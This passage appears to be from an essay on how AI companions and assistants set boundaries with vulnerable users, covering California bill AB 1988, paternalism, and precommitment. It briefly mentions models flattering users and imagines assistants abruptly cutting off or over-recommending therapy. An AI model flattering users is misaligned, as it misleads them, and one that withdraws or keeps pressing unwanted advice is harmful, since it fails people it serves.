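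Boundaries can hurt people if an assistant enforces them abruptly. AB 1988, the bill that the California committee analysed in April 2026, illustrates the risk. It would require a chatbot to warn a user who credibly expressed an intention to harm themselves or someone else. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The company would have to display a sympathetic message with links to a crisis line. The committee's analysis says the pause is meant to interrupt rumination and encourage the user to seek human support.

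Some people might well call the crisis line. Others would lose their only listener during a crisis, and could learn not to mention suicidal thoughts next time. Therapy clients already hide such thoughts because they fear being put in hospital. A model that stayed in the conversation while helping the person reach a crisis line would avoid this, as long as it could be trusted not to make the crisis worse. The tests with simulated patients give some reason to doubt that it could.

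A commenter on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objects to an instruction that Claude be "especially careful to not allow the user to develop emotional attachment". The commenter points out that keeping users at a distance is especially hard on people with no other relationships. This is a good objection to coldness, but an assistant can support other relationships without withdrawing its own help. It could help a lonely man write to an old friend, then ask the following week whether the friend had replied. Hearing about an assistant's limits in the first conversation will also hurt less than hearing about them after months of being told it would always be there.

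The charge of paternalism applies to some boundaries much more than to others. Professional boundaries restrict the therapist, and most of the norms in the table restrict only what the assistant says about itself or promises. Ruth loses no freedom if the assistant doesn't pretend to have a father, but she would lose some if it refused to discuss her marriage after ten in the evening or kept recommending a therapist after she had said no. Anthropic's policy on such recommendations seems about right. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help with personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

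Fraser and colleagues add that many people use companion chatbots alongside human relationships, and that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use. An assistant that treated every affectionate message as a sign of a problem would misjudge many of its users.

Users' preferences are harder to deal with. People rated flattering replies more highly than critical ones, and many complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model. In CompanionBench, simulated users tended to disclose less to models that were better at challenging them. A company that keeps its boundaries may therefore lose users to one that doesn't. This is a reason to put the most important boundaries into law, so that they bind every competitor.

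People's preferences change. Some people who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it almost at once. Some therapists deal with this by agreeing with a patient at the outset when phone calls between sessions are acceptable, before a crisis makes the question urgent. An assistant could offer something similar. In January, when Ruth wanted to become financially independent, she could have asked it to question any large loan to her family. In April it would have reminded her of that request, and she could still have decided to lend the money.
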